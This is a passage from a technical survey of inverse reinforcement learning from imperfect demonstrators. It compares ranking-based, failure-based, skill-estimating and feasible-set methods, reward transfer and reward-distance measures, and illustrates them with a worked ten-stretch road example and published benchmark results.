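People may want the same thing and differ only in how well they do it. Suppose the fast driver, with w = 0.81 and β = 5, shares the ten-stretch road with a learner who has the same w but a β of 1. The fast driver goes fast on nine stretches in ten and the learner on about six. A program that assumes β = 5 for both infers w = 0.74 from their 15 fast choices in 20. An agent that plans with this weight goes fast on every stretch, which is better than either driver does. As with other errors in β, the harm appears when the road changes. If going fast added three units of risk instead of two, the agent would slow down, although both drivers would prefer to go fast.

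An agent that reproduces its teachers' noise can't beat their average performance, even on the road where they drove. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove that if every demonstrator supplies the same number of trips, the policy learned by standard maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. To do better, a program needs a way to tell good driving from bad.

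### Ranked demonstrators

An expert's choices show which option is best but not how the others compare. If a driver always takes the motorway, the recordings can't show whether the coast road is slightly worse or a disaster. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, give a formal example of this and propose adding demonstrators of lower rank. Their method, which dates from 2011, uses only each demonstrator's rank and feature expectations μ_i. It looks for weights w that separate neighbouring ranks by the widest possible gaps, by minimising

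Σ (a_r − b_r) + C × (total slack)

The reward w·μ_i should be at most a_r for demonstrators in rank r and at least b_r for those in the next rank up, so b_r − a_r is the gap between the two ranks. Slack is the amount by which demonstrators' rewards violate these limits, and C sets the size of the penalty for it. The length of w is at most 1. The method never has to solve a planning problem.

Castro and colleagues tested learning from demonstrators of different ranks on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, a difference that the expert's route didn't reveal. An agent trained on demonstrators of four ranks did at least 20% better than one trained by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the expert alone.

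They then studied taxi drivers in Hangzhou, ranking them by the share of the day spent without a passenger. From ten drivers in each of three ranks, the program learned values for 2,203 road segments in both directions. It gave mountain roads a low value and the airport a high one, though the best drivers didn't go there especially often. These values are plausible, but Castro and colleagues did not test whether following them would help a driver find passengers sooner.

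Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Their method, T-REX, applies the noisy-choice model to pairs of trips. If R(i) is the total predicted reward of trip i, the probability that trip j is better is

exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

T-REX trains the network to maximise the log-probability of the given rankings. It mostly uses short fragments of trips, so a few demonstrations yield thousands of training pairs. An ordinary reinforcement learning program then maximises the learned reward.

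T-REX needs someone to supply the ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduce D-REX, which generates the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator's behaviour, makes the clone act randomly more and more often, and ranks trips with more random actions lower. For example, a clone of the fast driver goes fast on nine stretches in ten, on seven if half its choices are random, and on five if they all are. Ranking the faster trips higher implies that going fast is better, so the agent goes fast on all ten.

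The table gives the scores of both methods on Atari video games. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, and they differed between the two experiments.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX agent | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
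| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. D-REX also beat its best demonstration on two simulated robots, by 77% and 418%. Each score is the best of three training runs, so the results somewhat overstate typical performance. The Q*bert scores are also weak evidence that the programs inferred what the demonstrators wanted, because the T-REX agent found a repeatable way to score points that no demonstration contained, and its learned reward predicted the true scores poorly.

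T-REX worked despite moderate errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it performed well with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. When crowdworkers ranked videos of the Atari demonstrations, they got 63% to 88% of the pairs right, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which an agent is certain to beat its teachers on average:

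best possible reward − teachers' average reward > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the agent's feature expectations and those of the best policy. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 adds 1 to the right-hand side. Bad teachers are therefore easier to beat, provided the program can still learn an accurate reward from them.

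An agent can outperform its teachers without learning accurate weights, however. On the ten-stretch road, ranking the fast driver above the learner shows only that w is above 2/3. If the weights must be penalties that add up to 1, choosing w by the widest gap or by the T-REX formula leads to w = 1. An agent with that weight outperforms both teachers on this road, but on another road it would drive fast however dangerous that was. To prevent this, the ranking would have to include trips that rank low because the driver took too much risk.

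### Learning from failures

Learner drivers produce plenty of failed trips, and calling a trip a failure is much easier than writing down a reward. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, extended maximum entropy to use such trips. Their program maximises

entropy + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2)·Σ θₖ²

where zₖ is the agent's total of feature k minus the average total in the failed trips. The agent must still match the features of the successful trips. The reward weights are the sum of two sets. The program adjusts the first set until the agent matches the successes, as in ordinary maximum entropy. The second set has a formula:

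weight from failures = (agent's features − failures' features) / λ

If the agent collides less often than the failed trips did, this weight is negative and discourages collisions further. λ starts large and then shrinks, so the failed trips have little effect at first.

A failed trip may be fine in most respects. If successes and failures have similar amounts of a feature, an agent that matches the successes is also close to the failures on that feature. The second weight therefore stays small, and the failures have little effect on what the agent learns from the things the driver did right.

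The main experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues gave the program successes and failures from five starting positions, then tested the agent from new ones. Over 20 runs, the agent earned more of the true reward than one trained with ordinary maximum entropy, even when the failed trips also headed for the target. It still did better when the successes came from 2,000 starting positions and the failures from only five. Ordinary maximum entropy learned a flat reward around the obstacle, while the program learned from the failures that this area was bad.

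Shiarlis and colleagues also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real robot around people, and 59 simulated trips that deliberately broke social rules, such as by running into people or following them. As before, using the failures gave better results. But nobody knows the expert's true reward, so they fitted a reward to each set of recordings, treated these rewards as the true ones, and generated new demonstrations from them. The test therefore doesn't show whether people would have preferred the resulting robot.

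### Estimating each person's errors

IRLEED, the method that Beliaev and Pedarsani propose, needs neither rankings nor labels of success. It only needs to know which demonstrator produced which trip. All demonstrators share the reward weights θ, but demonstrator i acts on slightly wrong weights, θ + εᵢ, and with a personal βᵢ:

Pᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ·Q(s,a)), with Q computed from θ + εᵢ

The bias εᵢ represents a mistaken view of what is good. IRLEED chooses θ and all the εᵢ and βᵢ to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. If gᵢ is demonstrator i's features minus the features the model expects, the gradients are

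- for θ: Σ βᵢgᵢ
- for εᵢ: βᵢgᵢ
- for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ

More reliable demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared weights.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED mainly on a grid with five simulated demonstrators, each supplying 40 trips. Across 121 combinations of bias and reliability, IRLEED's agent earned an average of 30.3% more reward than an agent trained with standard maximum entropy. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were reliable but biased. They also compared IRLEED with IQ-Learn, the method it builds on, in two control tasks with three demonstrators each. The scores for these tasks are relative to the best demonstrator, who scores 1.

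| Task | Demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Biased, unreliable | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Balancing a pole | Biased, reliable | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Biased, unreliable | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Biased, reliable | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED also benefited more from human data than IQ-Learn did. Adding recordings of human players to those of a trained program raised IRLEED's score on Space Invaders from 768 to 910, while IQ-Learn's stayed at about 755.

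Even so, the shared weights may be wrong. The recordings can't determine the split between θ and the biases, as with MSRD's task and strategy rewards, so Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large biases in the neural-network version. On the ten-stretch road, with β = 5 for everyone and a squared penalty, the shared weight would be the average of the drivers' individual weights, which is correct only if their biases cancel out. The biases roughly cancelled out in the grid test, where the researchers drew them from a distribution centred on zero, but real learners may nearly all be too cautious.

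A more recent method, LEOS-IL, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), assumes that everyone mixes the same two behaviours, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. It trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Skilled people produce good actions more often, so if their skill levels were known, these predictions could be converted into the probability that each action is good. Because the skill levels are unknown, the method starts with random ones, scores each action by this probability, re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their actions that look good, and repeats. It then trains an agent to maximise the scores.

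In the harder of two tests, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the optimal policy. On a simulated four-legged robot, LEOS-IL scored 5,932, while the best of five other methods trained on the same data scored 1,473. GAIL scored 5,542 when trained on only the optimal actions. On a running robot, LEOS-IL scored 7,335, the best of the other five scored 3,976, and GAIL trained on only the optimal actions scored 9,194. But Pan and colleagues created the demonstrators by mixing actions from two trained policies, exactly as LEOS-IL assumes, and people's mistakes are less uniform.

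### Knowing how far someone falls short

A racing team can record professionals, test drivers and juniors, and it may know roughly how much slower the juniors are. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, show what this adds. They don't pick a single reward but describe the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the demonstrations. Under a feasible reward, the expert must be optimal, and each weaker demonstrator i must satisfy

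expert's value ≤ demonstrator i's value + ξᵢ

in every state, where ξᵢ is the most that demonstrator i can fall short.

On the ten-stretch road, an expert who always goes fast allows any w from 2/3 to 1. Now add the learner, who goes slow on four stretches in ten, and suppose we know that this costs at most 2 units of reward. Each slow choice loses 3w − 2, so

4(3w − 2) ≤ 2

and w is at most 0.83. The expert shows that going slow is worse, and the learner shows that it can't be much worse. This matters on a road where going fast adds six units of risk and is worthwhile only for a w above 0.86. The expert's driving leaves open what to do there, but every weight that also fits the learner says to go slow.

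Poiani and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the expert and a weaker demonstrator choose different actions in one state and behave identically afterwards. If the rewards for the two actions lie between 0 and 1, the expert's choice rules out half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the weaker demonstrator is also known to lose at most 0.2 in reward by its choice, only 18% of all possible pairs remain.

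A weaker demonstrator adds nothing if they behave exactly like the expert or if the bound is too loose. With a bound of 4 units, for example, the learner wouldn't rule out any w up to 1. The most informative demonstrators act differently from the expert and lose little by it. The learner also needs enough recordings of them to estimate how often they take each action, including rare ones. Poiani and colleagues prove how many observations this takes but don't test the approach on data.

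They also require one optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It limits how much each demonstrator can lose relative to optimal driving and keeps the rewards that satisfy every limit. If the fast driver loses at most 1 unit over ten stretches, w must be at least 0.63. If the learner loses at most 2, w must lie between 0.56 and 0.83. Together, the two limits place w between 0.63 and 0.83, although neither driver is optimal.

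Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can be enough to infer the reward if they are good at different things. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. From the feasible set of rewards, they chose the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a baseline policy. They measured how far the optimal policy under the true reward fell short of the highest possible total under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this gap shrank from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy, the gap only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the demonstrators' typical behaviour, and each of them missed 19 shortcuts. A small gap doesn't guarantee that the recovered reward is informative, since a reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0.

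A second test avoids this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a language model on five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. When trained on all five demonstrators, the model scored a correct answer higher than a slightly wrong one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% a constant reward would get.

Someone has to supply the bounds, however. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while checking how well the result performs.

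### When a slow driver is not a bad fast driver

All these methods assume that the demonstrators share a goal, but the slow driver, with w = 0.52, has a different goal from the fast driver. Suppose someone who values speed ranks the slow driver below the fast one. Any w above 2/3 fits this ranking perfectly, so neither Castro and colleagues' method nor T-REX would give any sign that the assumption is false. The resulting agent goes fast on all ten stretches. By the slow driver's standard, this loses 4.4 units, ten times as much as the slow driver's one fast choice.

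Slack would reveal a problem only if no single set of weights could explain the ranking, such as when two judges had opposite standards. Even then, Castro and colleagues suggest removing or swapping demonstrators who seem to have the wrong rank, which could delete a minority's preference from the data. The taxi ranking may already place some drivers wrongly, since it treats a driver who accepts fewer passengers for a calmer day as a poor one.

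Labelling the slow driver's trips as failures could be worse. Suppose the agent currently drives fast on half its trips, averaging 15 minutes and 20 units of risk, while the slow driver averages 19 minutes and 12 units. If λ is 10, Shiarlis and colleagues' formula gives time a weight of (15 − 19)/10 = −0.4 and risk a weight of (20 − 12)/10 = +0.8, so the agent is rewarded for taking risks because the slow driver avoided them. Matching the successful trips limits the damage on familiar roads but not on new ones.

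D-REX gets its ranking from the driving, so it would recover the slow driver's preference if it learned from that driver alone. If it learned from one fast and one slow driver together, its clone of them would go fast half the time and adding noise would not change that share, which a researcher could notice. But with three fast drivers and one slow one, the clone would go fast on seven stretches in ten. Noise would lower that share, and D-REX would infer that all four drivers prefer to go fast.

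LEOS-IL would separate the two drivers but couldn't identify which one was good. Their behavior fits skill levels of 0.9 for the fast driver and 0.1 for the slow one if going fast is optimal, and the reverse if going slow is optimal. Pan and colleagues know that their labels can come out reversed, and they correct this by asking an expert about a few actions. If that expert likes to drive fast, LEOS-IL would assign the slow driver a skill level of 0.1, which means being wrong nine times in ten.

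The feasible-set methods can exclude the true reward if the bound on a demonstrator's loss is set too low. Measured by the fast driver's reward, the slow driver loses about 4 units. If the bound is set at 2, the expert and the slow driver together allow only weights between 0.67 and 0.74, which excludes the fast driver's 0.81. Kim and colleagues assume that the bounds never exclude the true reward, but a violation wouldn't produce an error, because a constant reward satisfies any bound and the feasible set is therefore never empty. The only warning is that the remaining rewards make the options nearly equal.

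IRLEED comes closest to detecting the slow driver's preference, because it would give that driver a high β and a large, consistent bias. Someone could recognise the preference from these numbers, but IRLEED treats the bias as an error and removes it from the shared reward. With only these two drivers, the shared weight would again be the pooled 0.67.

A simpler model, with one reward for everyone and a separate β for each driver, would fit the slow driver badly. If w = 0.81 and β can't be negative, the best fit treats the slow driver as choosing at random, which makes their record about 40 times less probable than their own weight does. Checking the fit for each driver would therefore catch this case, but it would miss someone who goes fast on six stretches in ten, because a low β explains that record as well as a lower w does. A bad fit also wouldn't prove that the slow driver has a different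 goal. A learner who wants to save time but overestimates the danger could produce the same record on this road.

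## Does an agent trained on the recovered reward reach its goal?

Suppose the ten-stretch road leads to a meeting that starts in 15 minutes. A fast stretch takes 1 minute and a slow one takes 2, so a driver has to go fast on at least five stretches to arrive on time. An agent that chooses as the fast driver does, with w = 0.81 and β = 5, arrives on time in 99.99% of attempts. An agent with the pooled weight of 0.67 does so in 62%, and one that chooses as the slow driver does, with w = 0.52, in only 0.2%. The last agent's low success rate isn't due to an inference error, because 0.52 is the slow driver's correct weight.

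### Four measures of success

Studies judge recovered rewards in four main ways:

- error in the weights, the distance between the recovered weights and the true ones;
- likelihood of held-out behaviour, the probability that the model gives to recordings left out of the fitting;
- regret, the true reward an agent loses by acting on the recovered reward;
- goal-reaching rate, the share of attempts in which an agent arrives within the allowed time and without a failure that ends the attempt.

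The table shows how three agents score under the slow driver's reward. The held-out recording covers ten more stretches, and the slow driver goes fast on one of them. The likelihood is the typical probability of each choice.

| Agent's w | Error in w | Likelihood per choice | Regret over ten stretches | Arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 72% | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.67 | 0.15 | 50% | 2.2 | 62% |
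| 0.81 | 0.29 | 12% | 4.0 | 99.99% |

The agent with the correct weight is the best of the three by every measure except arriving on time, where it is the worst. Better planning would make it arrive on time even less often. An agent that always takes the better option under w = 0.52 never goes fast, so it takes 20 minutes and always misses the meeting.

Agents that match the demonstrators' feature expectations can still differ in how often they arrive in time. An agent that tosses a coin on every stretch to choose between fast and slow averages 15 minutes and 20 units of risk, and arrives in time in 62% of attempts. An agent that tosses a coin once, and then goes fast or slow throughout, has the same averages but arrives in time in 50% of attempts. One that alternates between fast and slow also has the same averages and always arrives in time.

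Nobody knows a human driver's true reward, so researchers can't compute regret or the error in the weights. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), which introduced the CIOC method, therefore compared its aggressive, evasive and tailgating agents with unused demonstrations of the same style, using average speed and the time spent within two car-lengths of other cars. Tian and colleagues reported the likelihood of the demonstrations. Huang and colleagues reported this too, along with how far the model's features were from the driver's. These measures show whether an agent drives like the person, but not whether it reaches its goal.

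Studies define reaching the goal differently. In *CORAL* (2026), a study of simulated city driving, an attempt succeeds if the car comes within 3 metres of the end of its route, and fails if it collides, gets stuck or runs out of time. In *InDRiVE* (2025), the car must also avoid lane violations, driving in the wrong direction and leaving the road. A car that crosses a lane boundary on its way to the destination can therefore succeed in *CORAL* but fail in *InDRiVE*.

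Crash rates can be misleading without arrival rates. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a planner on 36 simulated routes with and without the term that rewards progress. Removing the term reduced collisions from 10 to 2 but also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15. The researchers wrote this term themselves rather than inferring it from demonstrations, but a recovered reward that gives progress too little weight could have the same effect.

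### Training a new agent on a learned reward

Some methods produce a policy along with the reward, and the policy can work even if the reward doesn't. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested this in a maze where an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways from simulated data, trained new agents on them, and measured how much true reward each agent earned, with scores closer to zero being better. They then moved the wall and trained agents again on the same rewards.

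| Reward | Policy learned along with the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of trips | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies that AIRL learned from demonstrations did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the AIRL rewards did badly even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable in the places AIRL's policy visited and wrong elsewhere. A new agent explores those other places too. A good score for AIRL's policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward is good.

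Training can also fail when the recovered reward is adequate, which may be why the agent trained on the reward recovered from Likmeta and colleagues' largest group of drivers performed so badly.

In *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019) varied the quality of the demonstrations by replacing some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. In their task, a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill, which it can do only by first building up speed in the valley. The researchers divided the task by hand into gathering speed and climbing. As they replaced more actions, agents trained by behaviour cloning took longer to reach the top and sometimes never got there. Agents trained on the recovered reward still found the best way up.

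This supports learning a reward from unskilled drivers rather than copying them, at least when their mistakes are random. However, Hwang and colleagues report average rewards and example trips but not the share of attempts that succeeded. Their method also relies on the same condition as GIRL, which couldn't distinguish the fast driver from the slow one on the ten-stretch road.

In another test, they moved the goal in a four-room building. Agents learned fastest from a mixture of 80% recovered reward and 20% original reward. The original reward already identified the new goal, so the test shows that the recovered reward can speed up learning, but not that it could guide an agent to the new goal by itself.

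### Learning from successes and failures

A single mistake can make a goal unreachable, for example if a robot pushes an object off the table. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a trap state as one from which every action leads to another trap state. Demonstrators who always succeed never visit trap states, so their recordings don't show that these states are bad.

TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations and collects failures while its own agent is learning. It gives every state in a trip a label, positive if the trip succeeded and negative if it failed. In a trip of T steps, the size of the label at step t is

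1 − (1 − f(t))^t, where f(t) = (exp(αt) − 1) / (exp(αT) − 1)

The constant α controls how strongly the labels concentrate near the end of the trip. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the labels are 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and 0.97 at step 8. Early states get small labels because they usually have little to do with how the trip ended. A neural network learns to predict the labels from the states, and its predictions serve as the reward. The agent trains on this reward and makes new trips, which the program labels and adds to the data.

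Li and colleagues compared TW-CRL with six other methods on eight tasks. The table shows the average reward earned on four of them.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, first version | 253 | 196 |
| Maze with traps, second version | 201 | 114 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | −34.9 | −76.1 |
| Robot arm reaching a point | −6.0 | −6.0 |

TW-CRL did best on seven of the eight tasks and matched the best method on the other. In the first maze, its agent found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations used. Agents that learned from only successful trips or only failed ones improved more slowly and ended up slightly worse. Replacing the gradual labels with a constant +1 or −1 also worsened performance, especially in the second maze.

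In another test, all the demonstrations ended in one part of the first maze, but the goal could then appear anywhere. Average reward fell by 13% for TW-CRL, 37% for SASR, which also learns from failures, and 65% for GAIL. TW-CRL trained with the new goals, so this test measures how well it adapts rather than how well a finished reward transfers. The results are average rewards rather than success rates, and the failures came from a learning program rather than weak human drivers.

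Failure labels would help with the meeting only if the state included the time. Every trip on the ten-stretch road passes through the same places, whether or not the driver arrives in time. If half the trips are late, each place gets as many negative labels as positive ones, all of the same size, so they average to zero. If the state also includes the minutes used so far, the network can learn that reaching the ninth stretch after 9 minutes is good and reaching it after 16 minutes is bad.

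### Racing rewards learned from comparisons

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* directly measures whether agents complete laps in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Its rewards came from comparisons between drives, not from demonstrations. The researchers recorded 56 solo drives by the game's own computer drivers and formed 1,429 pairs, preferring the drive with the shorter lap time in each. They used these pairs to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track and left the rest of the reward unchanged. They then trained agents to drive all 552 of the game's cars on one circuit, and counted a lap as incomplete if it took 30 minutes or more.

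| Reward | Weight on progress | Lap time in seconds | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.17 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.00 |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.00 |

Soft-TAC is the study's new method, and cross-entropy is the standard one. The counts of incomplete laps are averages over six training runs. Each count seems to be a total for all 552 cars, since each car drives only three laps. If so, even the worst agents completed over 99% of their laps. The learned reward helped in a few difficult cases, but the default reward was already adequate for most cars.

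The two methods learned very different weights from the same pairs because they treat wrong predictions differently. A single weight on progress can't explain every pair. With cross-entropy, the pairs that the model gets wrong keep pulling the weight down, while the pull from correctly predicted pairs fades as the weight grows. The weight stops at 0.5, where the two balance. Soft-TAC instead minimises

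1 − average of y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trips, and y is 1 if the first is preferred and −1 otherwise. The tanh function levels off in both directions, so badly wrong predictions stop affecting the weight. This helped here, but it could do harm if the pairs came from several people. A minority who prefer slow driving would look just like errors.

The study also trained agents with the aggressive and timid weights given earlier, and both kinds learned their styles. Compared with agents trained on the default reward, the aggressive agents collided and left the track more often but didn't finish significantly higher. The timid agents collided less and finished lower. The aggressive agents finished ahead of the timid ones.

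### Why a reward can fail on another road

Reward shaping is the name for the earlier way of altering a reward with a number h for each state without changing the driver's choices. It replaces R with

R(s,a,s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. Shaping is harmless on any road as long as the reward depends on the state the car actually reaches. If the program instead attaches the change to the action, the reward can fail when the roads change.

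Suppose a left turn leads to a main road with a reward of −5, and a right turn leads to a lane with a reward of −8. The driver turns left. A program recovers a reward that matches these values, except that it adds 10 for turning left and subtracts 10 for driving on the main road. Ignoring discounting, the left turn still totals −5 and the right turn −8, so the recovered reward fits the recordings perfectly.

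Now roadworks swap the two turns. Under the recovered reward, turning left into the lane totals 10 − 8 = +2, and turning right onto the main road totals −15. The agent therefore turns left and loses 8 instead of 5. It would have turned right if the bonus had been for reaching the main road rather than for turning left.

A recovered reward can also fail because the demonstrations didn't test every part of it. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. The same path is best under both rewards if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, a longer route away from the edge is best under one of them. Similarly, demonstrations on a dry road can't always show what a driver would want on ice.

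Demonstrators in different environments can reduce this ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition. They assume that the experts share one reward and follow the version of the noisy-choice model that values keeping good options open, with a known β. The reward must then have the form

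r(s,a) = log π(a|s)/β + v(s) − γ × average of v over the next states

where π is the expert's policy and v(s) is the value of being in state s. Every choice of v gives a reward that explains the expert perfectly, so one expert leaves one unknown number for each state.

A second expert with a different environment or discount factor gives another formula for the same reward. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the experts identify the reward up to an added constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. On a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough, one whose moves were random 20% of the time and another whose moves were random 40% of the time.

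No number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes on its own, like the weather. The ten-stretch road is an extreme case, because the next stretch never depends on the driver's choice. A program could add 5 units to the reward for both options on the third stretch without changing any driver's behavior. Knowing which features make up the reward can solve this problem. In an investment model with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

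A reward can transfer to a particular new environment without being fully identified. The experts already observed are enough if watching another expert in the new environment would not rule out any more candidate rewards. On a windy grid, the reward could never be fully identified, but the reward recovered from four experts, each acting in a different wind, was enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind.

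These conditions depend only on the environments. They can hold even if the fast driver was observed on one road and the slow driver on another. In that case, usually no single reward would fit both drivers exactly, but a program that looks for the closest fit would still return a reward.

### Averaging over the rewards that fit

If many rewards still fit the demonstrations, the program has to choose one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that picking an arbitrary reward that fits is too optimistic, while planning for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They prefer the policy with the lowest average regret over all the rewards that fit. An agent can find this policy by planning for the average reward, or centroid, as with the averaged group rewards in the highway simulator.

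The average depends on how plausible each reward is at the start. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally plausible seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can favour some policies over others. They restrict the rewards differently, so that every policy gets equal weight. The centroid then has a simple formula. For an expert who never makes mistakes, the expert's action gets a reward of 1 in every visited state and all other actions get 0. For an expert who follows the noisy-choice model, the reward is

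log(π(a|s) / probability of the expert's most common action in s)

For the fast driver, the centroid gives a reward of 0 for going fast and −2.2 for going slow. An agent that plans with these rewards goes fast on every stretch, as it should. But the centroid has no separate weights for time and risk, so we can't use it to predict what the driver would do on a riskier road. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the directions of movement on a simulated grid, their agents mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions.

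The formula for a faultless expert doesn't give the destination a higher reward either. If a new road layout lets an agent drive in circles through states the expert visited, taking the expert's action each time, the agent earns 1 per step, the same as it would for reaching the destination and staying there. Lazzati and Metelli did not measure how often agents arrived.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

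If the true reward is known, researchers can compare it directly with a recovered one, without training an agent. The comparison has to ignore shaping and scale. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, first removes any shaping by replacing R(s,a,s′) with

R(s,a,s′) + average of [γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

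On the ten-stretch road, the adjusted reward has only two values, one for each speed, so the correlation is always 1 or −1. Weights of 0.68 and 0.95 are at distance 0 because going fast is better under both. Weights of 0.66 and 0.68 are at distance 1 because the better speed under one is the worse speed under the other. Yet a driver with w = 0.68 who chooses wrongly on all ten stretches loses only 0.4 units.

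In the maze, EPIC predicted fairly well which rewards would train good agents. The rewards learned from labels and comparisons had distances of 0.03 and 0.06 from the true reward, while the AIRL rewards had distances of 0.40 and 0.89. But the EPIC distance depends on which transitions are included. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward with a false goal in a place that agents rarely visit, and agents trained on it did as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards. Its distance was only 0.02 when the transitions came from random movement, but 0.40 when they came from a mixture of random and expert movement.

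EPIC also limits how much regret a recovered reward can cause:

regret ≤ 16K × size of the true reward × distance / (1 − γ)

K is at least 1 and grows if the chosen transitions miss places that the agents visit. With γ = 0.9, K = 1 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.03 guarantees only that regret is below 4.8 units. An agent that earned 1 unit at every step would total 10.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this limit depends on the size of the reward values instead of on how much a policy can gain or lose. They propose a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action. They measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A small STARC distance guarantees that worst-case regret is small, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has large regret.

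Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a typical STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples is less reliable. In a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, although the estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. EPIC is also hard to compute exactly because it requires access to every transition, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out.

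These distances predict regret but not whether the agent reaches its goal. The slow driver's recovered reward has distance 0 from the true reward under all of them, but an agent trained on it misses the meeting. Computing the distances also requires knowing the true reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient from the racing study avoids this requirement by measuring how well a reward's ranking of trips agrees with a person's, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

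The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who adjusted eight reward weights by hand for a simulated spacecraft that had to land on a pad. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners could see the coefficient and in 20% when they couldn't. Agents trained with weights that Soft-TAC learned from 148 comparisons landed there in 70% of attempts. The default reward achieved 100%, so agents trained on rewards that matched someone's rankings still performed much worse than those trained on the default.

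### Why agents fail to arrive

The meeting's deadline is an example of a missing feature. In a model with only time and risk, every minute lowers the reward by the same amount, so the model can't represent a sudden loss after the fifteenth minute. Including the deadline requires recording the time used so far in the state and adding a bonus to the reward for arriving within 15 minutes.

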